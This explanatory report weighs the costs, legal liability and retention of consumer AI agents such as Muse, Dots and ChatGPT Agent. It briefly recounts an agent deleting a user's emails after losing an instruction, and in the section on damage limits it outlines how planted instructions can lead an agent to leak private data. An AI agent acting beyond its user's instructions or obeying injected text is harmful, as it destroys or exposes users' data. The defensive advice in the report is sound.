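| Rate of serious loss | Expected cost per task | Net gain if the agent succeeds 55% of the time | Net gain if it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | +2.95 | +7.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | +2.50 | +7.17 |
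| 1 in 100 | 5.00 | −2.00 | +2.67 |

At a 55 percent success rate, the user breaks even if about 1 task in 167 ends in a serious loss. Someone who uses the agent a few times a week could easily go half a year without finding out whether their own rate of serious losses is higher or lower than that.

A larger loss makes personal experience even more misleading. Suppose the agent causes a 5,000-dollar loss once in 1,000 tasks, and each user gives it 240 tasks a year. About 79 percent of users avoid a loss that year and gain 720 dollars each. The other 21 percent lose at least 4,280 dollars overall. The average user loses 480 dollars a year, even though nearly four in five would report in a survey that they were better off.

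Even a correct average understates the harm to people with little money, because it counts a 5,000-dollar loss as ten times as bad as a 500-dollar one regardless of how much the user has. Economists often assume that the value of money grows with its logarithm, so each dollar matters more to someone who has fewer. On that assumption, a person with 6,000 dollars in savings would pay about 10.74 dollars to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 dollars, which is more than twice the expected loss of 5 dollars.

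### What a clean record proves

A user who has never had a serious loss can work out how high the rate might still be. If the chance of a serious loss is *p* per task, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is simple:

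> Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks without a serious loss

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 300 tasks without a serious loss, which takes 15 months at 20 tasks a month, the rate is probably below 1 percent. But the boot return already loses money at a rate of 1 percent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tasks without a serious loss, or twelve and a half years.

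The rule also assumes that the tasks are alike and that the agent stays the same. Yue's weeks of testing didn't meet the first condition, because compaction began only with the larger inbox. Similarly, a year of safe grocery orders is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a mortgage application. The second condition fails when an update changes the agent.

Users can't estimate the rate of serious losses precisely from one bad experience either. After one serious loss in 300 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. News stories are even weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many tasks other people completed without trouble in the same week.

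British regulators have set up a form where people can describe their experiences with agents. The responses should show which kinds of harm occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm unless providers also publish how many tasks their agents carried out.

### Losses that a refund doesn't repair

If an agent orders the wrong television, a refund fixes most of the damage. If it gives a stranger someone's home address, money can't make the stranger forget it, and a person hiding from a violent former partner may have to move. Money also can't bring back deleted photographs of a dead parent or undo an angry message sent to a friend. People can try to price such losses by asking themselves what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, but most would struggle to answer consistently.

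Preventing these losses is often easier than putting a price on them. With a backup that the agent can't reach, a user can restore lost photographs in an hour. But a backup doesn't help once someone else has read a secret. Users who can't name a sum they would accept for having a secret disclosed should keep it out of the agent's reach, even if that means doing some tasks by hand.

Serious losses can also hit many users at once, because they share the same model, the same updates and often the same websites. Suppose a provider's agents handle a million tasks a day and 1 in 1,000 goes badly wrong. If the failures are unrelated, the provider gets about 1,000 complaints a day, and can hire staff and set money aside for them. If instead all of the year's failures come from one faulty update that harms 365,000 people in a single day, the failure rate over the year is the same, but the provider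 suddenly faces $182.5 million in losses at $500 each. Its customers may then wait months for help or never get their money back, and they could not have predicted this from the agents' clean record before the update.

Banks worry about many agents doing the same thing, even when it benefits customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 percent on average, into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. Paying 3 percent on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo 47 billion dollars a year. These banks therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to keep agents out. A customer with 5,000 dollars in such a checking account would gain at least 160 dollars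 a year by moving it, but can do so once by hand without giving an agent access.

### Who pays in the United States

In the United States, who bears the loss from an agent's unwanted payment depends heavily on how the agent paid. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. They limit customers' losses from theft, to as little as 50 dollars if the customer reports a stolen card promptly. But Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent the login details, even if the agent went beyond what the customer wanted. The customer would therefore normally bear the loss until they tell the bank that the agent may no longer act for them.

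Several banks have now written this into their terms. Wells Fargo's new agreement, which took effect on 24 November, treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi went further and made customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

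Citi's rule on hacking may not hold up in court. The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, treats transfers made with stolen login details as unauthorised in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers sign away its protections. A bank could argue that the customer chose to give the agent the login. Goodwin considers it largely settled how banks and customers divide losses, but CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, says it is uncertain how existing rules apply to agents' payments. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits to test the question.

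Credit cards protect users better. Under Regulation Z, a card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed, and Goodwin notes that the shop then usually bears the loss. This helps less if the agent ordered boots in the wrong size and the shop delivered them as ordered.

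It is still unclear when users can recover money from an agent's provider. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could answer that the user never said so. Courts would have to decide from what the user wrote and any other records. A written instruction such as "at least three hours between flights" therefore helps prevent the mistake and gives the user evidence if the agent makes it anyway.

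Even a user with a good case may not recover much. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for Americans limited its liability to the greater of 100 dollars or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months. For someone who had paid 20 dollars a month for a year, the limit would be 240 dollars, less than half of the 500-dollar loss in the example. Muse's no-fee returns on eligible purchases help more with ordinary mistakes, but they don't cover losses such as a deleted inbox.

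### Who pays in Britain and the European Union

British and European buyers often don't have to settle who was to blame, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. They may have to pay for return postage. The right to cancel covers boots in the wrong size, but not hotel rooms for fixed dates, plane tickets or fresh food. American law has no general equivalent, so American buyers depend on the shop's policy.

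Under payment law in Britain and the EU, refunds also depend first on whether the customer consented. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, and the customer bears at most 35 pounds or 50 euros of the loss unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest. A bank might say that a customer who gave an agent their password was grossly negligent. For many online payments, the customer has to confirm the amount and the recipient with a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint. This makes it harder for an agent to pay on its own, but once the customer confirms, the bank can treat the payment as authorised even if the agent picked the wrong product.

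The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, has focused on the companies that supply agents. When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers must explain an agent's risks, let users control it easily, and avoid surprises in their terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer.

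The CMA's earlier paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), uses the example of an agent that manages a household's shopping and finances. It suggests safeguards such as mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. These are recommendations to businesses, so a user can't recover a mistaken payment just by citing them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could help with losses other than payments. It treats software as a product and allows people to claim for destroyed or corrupted private data, such as family photographs, if a defect caused the loss. The directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business, so someone whose OpenClaw installation deletes their photographs may have nobody to sue.

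### Limits that don't depend on the agent

Because compensation is uncertain, users are better off limiting the possible damage beforehand. Yue's agent lost an instruction it had received as text, but read-only access to her account would have prevented it from deleting any emails. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* summarises similar advice for organisations, including giving an agent only the access it needs and requiring a person to approve high-risk actions.

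The next table compares such limits for a task with the same gain as the boot return, where the serious loss is a mistaken payment of 500 dollars. It assumes that topping up a separate card takes five minutes a month, spread over 20 tasks, a careful check of a payment takes three minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and completing the last step by hand takes five minutes. A quick approval takes five seconds and catches 17 percent, roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused early in a session.

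| Limit | Net gain if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Net gain if the rate is 1 in 100 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.50 | −2.00 | Everything |
| Separate card holding 100 dollars | +2.82 | +1.92 | Deleted mail, disclosed data, small wrong purchases |
| Careful confirmation of each payment | +1.90 | +1.00 | Errors the user misses, and harm before the payment |
| Quick confirmation of each payment | +2.56 | −1.18 | Most of the errors |
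| Read-only access, last step by hand | +1.33 | +1.33 | Disclosed data, bad advice |

The separate card is the best option at both rates because it limits the loss to 100 dollars and takes almost no time. It should be a prepaid or virtual card without an overdraft or automatic top-ups. A spending cap in the agent's settings is more convenient, but it works only if the provider's software works. With either, the user must raise the limit for a large purchase, which is a good time to check that purchase carefully.

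Read-only access takes more of the user's time but protects against more kinds of harm. Its net gain is the same at both rates because the agent can't make the payment. If serious losses are as rare as 1 in 1,000, read-only access costs the user 1.17 dollars more per task than no limit, which is a lot to protect a grocery order but little to protect a savings account. Albu reports that Citi already lets certain outside services read account information but bars agents from logging in or making transactions. Customers can therefore have an agent track their spending without giving it a password.

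Read-only access doesn't keep information private if the agent can also send it somewhere. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that attackers can steal data by planting instructions when an agent has access to private information, reads material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads bank statements shouldn't browse the web in the same session. OpenAI applies part of this idea to Dots. TechSpot reports that when Dots do research unasked, they use tools that can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser.

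Users should have agents ask for confirmation only before steps that can't be undone, such as emptying the trash. The Competition and Markets Authority and Britain's data protection regulator also advise people to check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. A user who gave an agent access to a shop account for one return can revoke that access the same day in about a minute. Malicious instructions in a later email then can't reach the account through the agent.

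Email needs the most care because many websites send password-reset links there, so anyone who controls the inbox can often take over the accounts connected to it. A user can give the agent its own email address and forward only what it needs, such as the order confirmation for the boots. Forwarding takes perhaps 20 seconds, or 11 cents of the user's time. The agent can then no longer spot an overlooked contract or a renewal notice by itself, so people who value that help may prefer to give it read-only access to the main inbox and have password resets sent to another address.

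## Reading what it means when people stop using an agent

Retention, the share of users who still use a product after a certain time, is a convenient but imperfect summary of the net-gain formula. Few users will estimate their rate of serious loss or time themselves returning boots, but they will keep an agent if it seems worth having and drop it otherwise. That decision can reflect drawbacks that are hard to measure, such as annoyance. But people sometimes give up things that help them and keep things that don't, as they have with an older kind of product.

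Personal informatics tools, such as step counters and budget apps, help people collect and reflect on data about themselves. Like agents, they were supposed to improve daily life, but many buyers soon stopped using them. *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices* (Koehler, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) cites an industry report that more than half of activity tracker owners no longer used them.

### Two months with a free gadget

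Koehler and colleagues offered 17 people, nearly all staff at a technology company, up to 1,000 dollars each for smart devices that would help with a personal goal, such as reducing neck pain or improving focus. About two months later, they asked what had become of the 49 devices. Ten were in use at least four days a week, and five were used only as ordinary watches or alarms. Eleven were not in use, but their owners planned to return to them. Another 22 had been abandoned for good, and one hadn't arrived.

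Participants abandoned almost 80 percent of the devices by the paper's count, or 45 percent if abandonment means they stopped using a device for good. They might also have tried harder with devices they had paid for themselves.

Some people stopped because they thought the devices were meant for athletes or people with health problems. Others learned nothing useful from the data or got tired of charging the battery. Three said a holiday had interrupted their use.

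Use and benefit often didn't go together. Three people benefited a lot. One improved her posture, one learned to control his anxiety and one lost weight. Two of them had stopped using their devices by the time Koehler and colleagues wrote up the study, though both planned to resume. Seven people were still using a device when they were interviewed, but only two because they found it useful. Four were curious or hoped the data would become useful one day, and one wore his tracker out of habit without looking at the data. The study included 17 people, too few to show how common each case is.

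### Why people stopped tracking

Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, surveyed 193 Americans who had once tracked their exercise, location or finances, and interviewed 12 people. They identified six main reasons for stopping:

| Reason for stopping | Exercise (68 people) | Location (42) | Finances (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of collecting and managing the data | 46% | 43% | 57% |
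| Unease about having or sharing the data | 3% | 45% | 2% |
| Discomfort with what the data revealed | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| Doubts about the data's quality | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Had learned enough | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Circumstances changed | 13% | 2% | 11% |

The paper also describes five ways people looked back on tracking. Some were frustrated that it hadn't worked, some felt guilty about stopping, some felt free, some still used what they had learned, and some noticed no major effect. Adding up the paper's figures for this last group gives about 34 percent of exercise trackers, 36 percent of location trackers and 29 percent of finance trackers, with anyone who gave two reasons counted twice. One interviewee had forgotten using a running app until the survey reminded her.

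For these people, the tool probably made little difference, although the survey relied on memory and didn't measure anyone's fitness or savings. For others, stopping was a sign of success. Everyone who stopped tracking their finances because they had learned enough still used what they had learned, and one compared her budgeting software to training wheels. Researchers call this happy abandonment. Another person had felt guilty each time she recorded a purchase she didn't need, and found she could stay within her budget without the app.

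How long people keep a tool doesn't depend only on how much effort it takes to use. *A Lived Informatics Model of Personal Informatics* (Epstein, Ping and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey in which 44 percent of people abandoned exercise tools within three months, compared with 26 percent for finance tools. Yet most people tracking their finances used spreadsheets, which take a lot of typing. People apparently put up with the work when they cared enough about the result.

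Attig and Franke (2020), in *Abandonment of personal quantification*, similarly found that among 159 former users of activity trackers, permanent abandonment was particularly associated with a loss of motivation to track. The association doesn't establish which came first, since people may lose interest because a tracker is disappointing.

### Pausing and quitting

Early models of personal informatics barely accounted for people who stop tracking. In 2010, Ian Li and colleagues described five stages: people prepare by choosing what to record, collect the data, integrate it into a usable form, reflect on it and act. These stages describe someone who wants to change a habit, but other people track their runs out of curiosity or because an insurer rewards them.

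In the 2015 lived informatics model of self-tracking, people decide to track, select a tool, and then collect, integrate and reflect on data more or less at the same time. Many later lapse, meaning they stop actively using the tool, and some resume with the same tool or a different one. Epstein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of lapse: forgetting, failing to keep up with maintenance, skipping entries on purpose and suspending use for a while. Between 14 and 17 percent of people who called themselves current trackers hadn't used their tool for a month or more.

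A company can easily mistake a pause in use for a customer leaving for good. *Reconsidering the Device in the Drawer* (Epstein, Kang and colleagues, 2016) used records shared by 141 people who had stopped wearing a Fitbit, a step counter. Fifty of them had worn it during at least three separate periods, with gaps of 30 days or more. If Fitbit had treated every 30-day gap as a lost customer, it would have counted each of these 50 people as lost at least twice before their latest lapse.

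Most of the 141 former Fitbit users didn't think they had finished with tracking. Only five said they had learned enough, while 70 felt guilty or frustrated, and 97 percent of those 70 said they would use a Fitbit again. Overall, about 108 people (77 percent) said they would. Fewer probably did, since saying so is easier than starting again. Still, about half of the guilty or frustrated group had stopped because they lost their Fitbit or didn't replace a broken one, so their stopping is only weak evidence that it was useless to them.

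Agent users can lapse for the same four reasons. They may forget that the agent exists, fail to renew an expired login, do an errand by hand because that is quicker, or have nothing to return this month. By the reasoning in the boot example, quick errands should be done by hand, so someone who uses an agent only twice a month may be choosing tasks well.

### What the same reasons would mean for an agent

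Each of the six reasons for giving up a tracker has a counterpart for agents. The last column gives the most likely interpretation, which could be wrong for a particular user.

| Reason | Example with an agent | What it suggests about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Instructing and correcting take too long | The agent costs this user more than it saves |
| Unease about data | The user no longer wants software reading the inbox | It may save time, but the risk seems too high |
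| Discomfort | The agent's monthly report shows overspending | The user may be giving up something useful |
| Doubts about quality | The agent reports a refund that never arrives | The success rate is too low, or checking costs too much |
| Got what they wanted | The agent has cancelled all the unwanted subscriptions | The user has already had most of the benefit |
| Changed circumstances | A carer no longer handles a parent's bills | Very little |

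The comparison with fitness trackers has limits, because people who give up a tracker have one less chore, while people who give up an agent have to go back to doing their returns and bills by hand. Quitting an agent is therefore stronger evidence that the person didn't find it worth using, unless the agent was doing things that nobody needed.

People also learn less from an agent than from a tool like a budget app, which they may stop needing once they've learned what groceries cost. Having an agent return a pair of boots doesn't make someone better at returning boots. So when people happily stop using an agent, it will more often be because they've cleared a backlog than because they've learned something.

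People most often gave up exercise and finance trackers because of the effort involved, and that reason does apply to agents. The user still has to set up the agent, renew its permissions and correct its mistakes, and OpenClaw users' complaints about approval requests show that this work can be irritating. The effort also has to be worthwhile for every task, whereas some people kept wearing a tracker because they hardly noticed it.

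### ChatGPT Agent and its successors

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use a web browser for tasks such as buying ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the project, reports that the agent peaked at about four million paying users a week around the launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped that 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would use it. Four million was 11 percent of the 35 million weekly users who paid, but only 0.6 percent of all 680 million weekly users.

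According to the same person, people didn't quite know what to use a general-purpose agent for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI turned to specialised agents with clearer purposes, such as one for shopping research, and some of the lost users may have moved to those.

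The 75 percent in the headline is the fall in weekly users, not necessarily the share of people who quit. If four million people tried the agent in its first week and then used it once a month, an average week would have about 920,000 users, which is also below one million, even though nobody had left. Given the reported problems, many people probably did leave, but the two weekly counts aren't enough to tell how many.

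A year after that launch, OpenAI announced a much larger number of users. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work together had more than 10 million weekly users by 21 July. ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks in people's apps and files, had launched less than two weeks earlier.

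Codex alone had about eight million users by the middle of the month, so ChatGPT Work had probably added no more than about two million people who weren't already using Codex. The total combines programmers with office workers, and paying users with free users. The company made the estimate itself, when interest in a new model was high and Sam Altman had repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage more use. The Next Web points out that the total reveals little about how often people return. It also can't show that people who gave up on ChatGPT Agent for household errands have changed their minds, because these are different products that people use mostly for work.

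### How many people use Muse

Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, that a quarter of them use it daily, and that shopping is the most common use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives internal figures from some weeks after the launch. More than four million people used Muse in some way each week, but only a little over three million gave it at least one instruction, so about a quarter of weekly users gave it no instructions. They may have been reading its notifications or checking on earlier tasks. Whether they count as users matters a lot for an agent that keeps working between conversations, because it can produce activity nobody asked for.

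Sensor Tower, a market research company, has estimated how many people return to the app. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026) gives its figures for the United States:

| Still using the app after | Muse | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 19% |
| 14 days | 23% | 16% |

Muse kept a larger share of its users than the chatbots did after both one week and two, but its lead shrank from 11 percentage points to 7. In the second week it lost 23 percent of its remaining users, compared with 16 percent for the chatbots. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people find an agent useful for errands. Many users won't have had a purchase to return in that time, and others will still be trying the agent out of curiosity.

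Advertising makes the numbers harder to interpret. Muse's share of Meta's estimated advertising spending rose from 23 percent in September to 39 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Ads attract people who are only mildly interested, which lowers retention, but they also remind existing users to open the app.

### Counts that depend on the provider

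OpenAI's Dots have been available on the 20-dollar plan only since 2 December, so it is too early to know how long subscribers on that plan will keep using them. Forlini quotes OpenAI as calling the earlier, higher-paying users eager early adopters. Even a high retention rate among them would be a poor guide to how many ordinary households will keep using a Dot.

Counts of users may also rise for reasons unrelated to benefit. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI will turn Dots on by default for business teams on 13 January, after a free trial. The redesigned phone app also puts them in the bottom menu, where people can easily open them by accident. But Ortiz, previously a sceptic, clicked the Dots tab at random and was soon impressed by what her Dot noticed without being asked. She might never have looked for such a product, so low use can mean that people haven't discovered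 a benefit yet.

Use can also fall because the provider limits it. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, had 800,000 paid weekly users in early November. Musk called its costs unsustainably high. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reports that users complained about cuts to their usage limits, and that one had used up an allowance four days early. Such a person would look less active that week despite wanting to use the agent more.

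### Why retention doesn't measure benefit

Even an accurate retention figure doesn't reveal how many users benefit. Suppose that 45 percent of an agent's users are still using it after three months. Three quite different situations would produce that figure:

| Users who gain from the agent | Of these, still using it | Of the others, still using it | Remaining users who gain | Leavers who would have gained |
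|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 89% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 20% | 85% | 35% | 38% | 5% |

In each row, people who gain are at least twice as likely to stay as people who don't, so continued use is some evidence of benefit. But the agent helps most users in the first row and harms or does nothing for most users in the last. A researcher would have to measure the gain separately to tell these situations apart.

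Some people will quit a useful agent because they were unlucky at the start. If an agent succeeds 55 percent of the time, it will fail the first two tasks for about one user in five (0.45 × 0.45). Someone who gives up at that point loses an average of 2.50 dollars on every later task like the boot return.

Luck can also keep people using an agent that is bad for them on average. In the earlier example of a rare $5,000 loss, the nearly four in five users who escaped it in the first year would happily renew.

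Habit can have the same effect, as it did for the man who wore a tracker without looking at the data. So can the effort of switching. If explaining a weekly grocery order takes half an hour, a user who has explained ten such tasks would need five hours, worth 100 dollars at 20 dollars an hour, to explain them all to a better agent. In their study of trackers, Epstein and colleagues similarly noted that people may stay with a familiar tool that no longer suits their goals. Providers could reduce the work of switching by letting users export their instructions.

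Lost skill is a more troubling reason to keep using an agent. Suppose someone used to update the household budget in 20 minutes, hands the job to an agent, and after a year would need 35 minutes to do it by hand. With the boot example's other numbers, each use of the agent costs 10.08 dollars, including the user's time, the agent's price and the risk of errors. Doing the budget by hand would cost 11.67 dollars, so the user is right to keep the agent, which saves 1.58 dollars each time. But with the skill intact, the job would cost only 6.67 dollars, so the user is 3.42 dollars worse off each time than if they had never started using the agent. Practice might bring the skill back, but the retention figure would count the user as a loyal customer without showing this loss.

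Commissions can also make usage a misleading sign of benefit. Osmonbekov reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the average purchase through Muse was over $200 and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. If Muse makes it easy for people to buy things they later regret, Meta's income and its count of active users both rise.

### Retention figures that would tell users more

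The most useful measure would be the share of tasks that experienced users give to the agent, such as the percentage of their product returns in a month. These users have tried both ways, so their repeated choice is better evidence than a download or a first attempt. This measure is also fairer to occasional users. Someone who makes one return a month and always delegates it would score 100 percent, whereas a weekly count of users would miss them about three weeks in four. Providers would need separate figures for each kind of task, because an agent can be good at returns and bad at booking flights.

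The period has to suit the task. Three months covers about 13 weekly grocery orders, which is enough for the novelty to wear off. Car insurance comes up for renewal once a year, so a provider would have to wait until the next renewal to learn whether people delegate it again.

Usage figures should include only tasks that the user asked for and didn't have to redo. Otherwise, an agent that needs three attempts to find the right boots looks three times as popular as one that finds them on the first. Separate figures for people who chose to pay after a free trial would also help. Even payment can mislead when the agent is part of a larger subscription, since someone may keep ChatGPT for its chatbot and never open a Dot.

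Providers could learn a lot from people who stop using an agent by asking what they do now. Someone who has gone back to filling in return forms themselves probably found the agent more trouble than it was worth, while someone who has moved to a rival agent still wants to delegate. Someone who has dropped a task altogether, such as the half-hourly news check, may never have needed it done. A provider could ask this in one question on the cancellation page, and ask again three months later to find out who has come back.

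## Running a fair test of a claimed benefit

A randomised trial can show how households would have managed without an agent, which usage figures can't. Trials of smart thermostats show how different the result can be from what people expected. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed two trials with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered. A random half were offered a free smart thermostat, including installation, and the rest kept their existing one. The new thermostat followed a weekly temperature schedule that people could change from their phones.

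Engineering forecasts for such homes predicted savings of 1.3 percent on electricity and 4.0 percent on gas. Manufacturers promised larger savings. The thermostat maker ecobee advertised on its website savings of up to 23 percent on heating and cooling, compared with a home kept at a constant temperature.

The researchers had 18 months of meter readings. According to the paper's 2024 revision, the thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09 percent and increased gas use by 1.70 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. The gas result rules out the saving forecast for gas. The much smaller saving forecast for electricity, 1.3 percent, remains possible because the 95 percent range, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 4 percent less use to 4 percent more.

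The thermostats worked, and records from 372 homes show that almost everyone programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. Typical schedules matched the government's advice on saving energy, but people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Homes with efficient schedules used 8 to 19 percent less gas than homes without the device, but their owners chose those schedules, so the saving may reflect the kind of people they were.

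How well a device performs is therefore different from how much a household gains from it. The engineers modelled what the thermostat could do if people left it alone, and the trials measured what happened once people lived with it. An agent's pass rate also measures performance, so it doesn't account for the extra boots someone may order because returns have become easy. A trial can also underestimate the gain, because people who turned up the heating presumably felt warmer but the meters recorded only their gas use.

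### Where 330 billion dollars comes from

The best-known figure for AI at home is also a forecast. *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026), from the American arm of the consulting firm PwC, estimates that AI could be worth up to $330 billion a year to households in the United States. PwC's summary, *The $330 billion opportunity in household AI* (2026), names Meta as the sponsor. The study came out in July, two months before Meta launched Muse.

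PwC covers chatbots as well as agents, and calculates the value like this:

> Value per user = (hours saved × value of an hour + costs avoided) × share of the benefit that counts
>
> Total value = value per user × number of users

The main assumptions are enough for a rough reconstruction. It uses an average wage of about 33 dollars an hour and 265 million American adults, and leaves out avoided costs such as late fees. PwC's figures for time saved range from 18 percent for looking after children and pets to 42 percent for shopping, with a simple average of 28 percent.

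| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid household activity | 233 minutes a day per adult | 1,417 hours a year |
| Time saved with AI | 28% | 397 hours |
| Share that counts | 27% | 107 hours |
| Value of an hour | 33 dollars | about 3,540 dollars per user |
| Users | 40% of adults, or 106 million | about 375 billion dollars |

This is somewhat above $330 billion, possibly because PwC also adjusts for things like income and location. PwC's breakdowns differ from each other by more than that. Its values for six types of household work add up to about $327 billion, while its values for five types of household add up to $412 billion. PwC counted a different share of the saved time for each type of household to get the higher figure, and used a single average share for the lower one.

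PwC's figure of 40 percent of adults is a projection for 2031, although PwC says it values what AI can do today. The projection starts from today's 11 percent and assumes growth of about 30 percent a year. With 11 percent instead of 40, the same method gives about 91 billion dollars.

The time savings are forecasts as well. PwC cites *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about how much of 17 household tasks machines could take over. On average, the experts expected 39 percent of the time spent on these tasks to be automatable within ten years. They answered in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and the study did not time any housework.

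Automating cooking or laundry presumably requires machines that can move things, but PwC's examples are mostly software that plans, reminds and advises. Chores account for 162 billion dollars, half of the total. If software cut the time spent on chores by 5 percent instead of 30, the time saved would be worth 27 billion dollars and the total would fall to 192 billion.

For *How would clinicians use time freed up by technology?* (2024), the Health Foundation asked 560 British clinicians to imagine that technology had freed three hours of their week. Some 46 percent would have spent part of that time on patients, and they allocated an average of 59 percent of it to them, so patients would have received 27 percent of the freed time overall. The Health Foundation warns against treating this figure as a general rule, even for hospitals.

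In a household, the 27 percent probably makes the estimate too low. It excludes most of the freed time because people may spend it on leisure, but an hour of rest is worth something to a tired parent. The formula also applies the 27 percent to avoided costs, so avoiding a 30-dollar late fee counts as 8.10 dollars.

PwC counts saved time and avoided fees in dollars and scores mental load and wellbeing separately, but its formula doesn't subtract anything for subscriptions, supervision or errors. From its interviews with carers, PwC concludes that hands-off automation has had limited value so far because people still monitor and double-check it. If each user spent ten minutes a day supervising the agent, the daily saving would fall from 65 minutes to 55 and the total by about 50 billion dollars. Subscriptions at 20 dollars a month for 106 million people would reduce the total by about another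 25 billion.

For comparison, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment, offering each person one randomly chosen amount between 1 and 500 dollars. They estimated from the share who accepted each offer that users would want 124.50 dollars on average, though half would accept 11.40 or less. They estimated the total across all users at 172 billion dollars a year. A July update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at 183 billion.

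PwC's total is about 260 dollars a month per user, twice the average in that survey and more than 20 times the median, even though the survey question also covered AI at work, which PwC leaves out. The survey has weaknesses too. Nobody had to give anything up, and the true average may be higher because 12 percent of people refused even 500 dollars. People in 2026 also can't say what the AI of 2031 will be worth to them. But their answers do reflect the fees and annoyances they have noticed.

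### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test is a household log. People write down how long each errand takes and what goes wrong, for a month without the agent and then a month with it. This avoids relying on memory, which led developers in METR's study to misjudge their own speed. But the two months may differ in other ways. People often look for help when they are unusually busy, and if the next month is quieter, the agent will seem to have saved them time.

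A log of what the agent did is even weaker evidence of benefit. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the reminders on one person's phone. In eight runs, it reviewed 30 days of personal data, changed a reminder when it found a repeated pattern, and changed nothing when the evidence was limited. This showed that the agent could do its job, but the test didn't measure whether the person slept better.

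Choosing at random which days to use the agent makes the comparison fairer, because a busy day is equally likely to fall in either group. This works well for daily tasks such as sorting email, but badly for errands that can wait, such as returning a purchase, because people will save them for the next day with the agent. For those errands, it is better to toss a coin each time one comes up to decide whether to use the agent, and then do it promptly either way. Neither method can show whether people lose skills by relying on the agent, since they keep practising whenever they work by hand.

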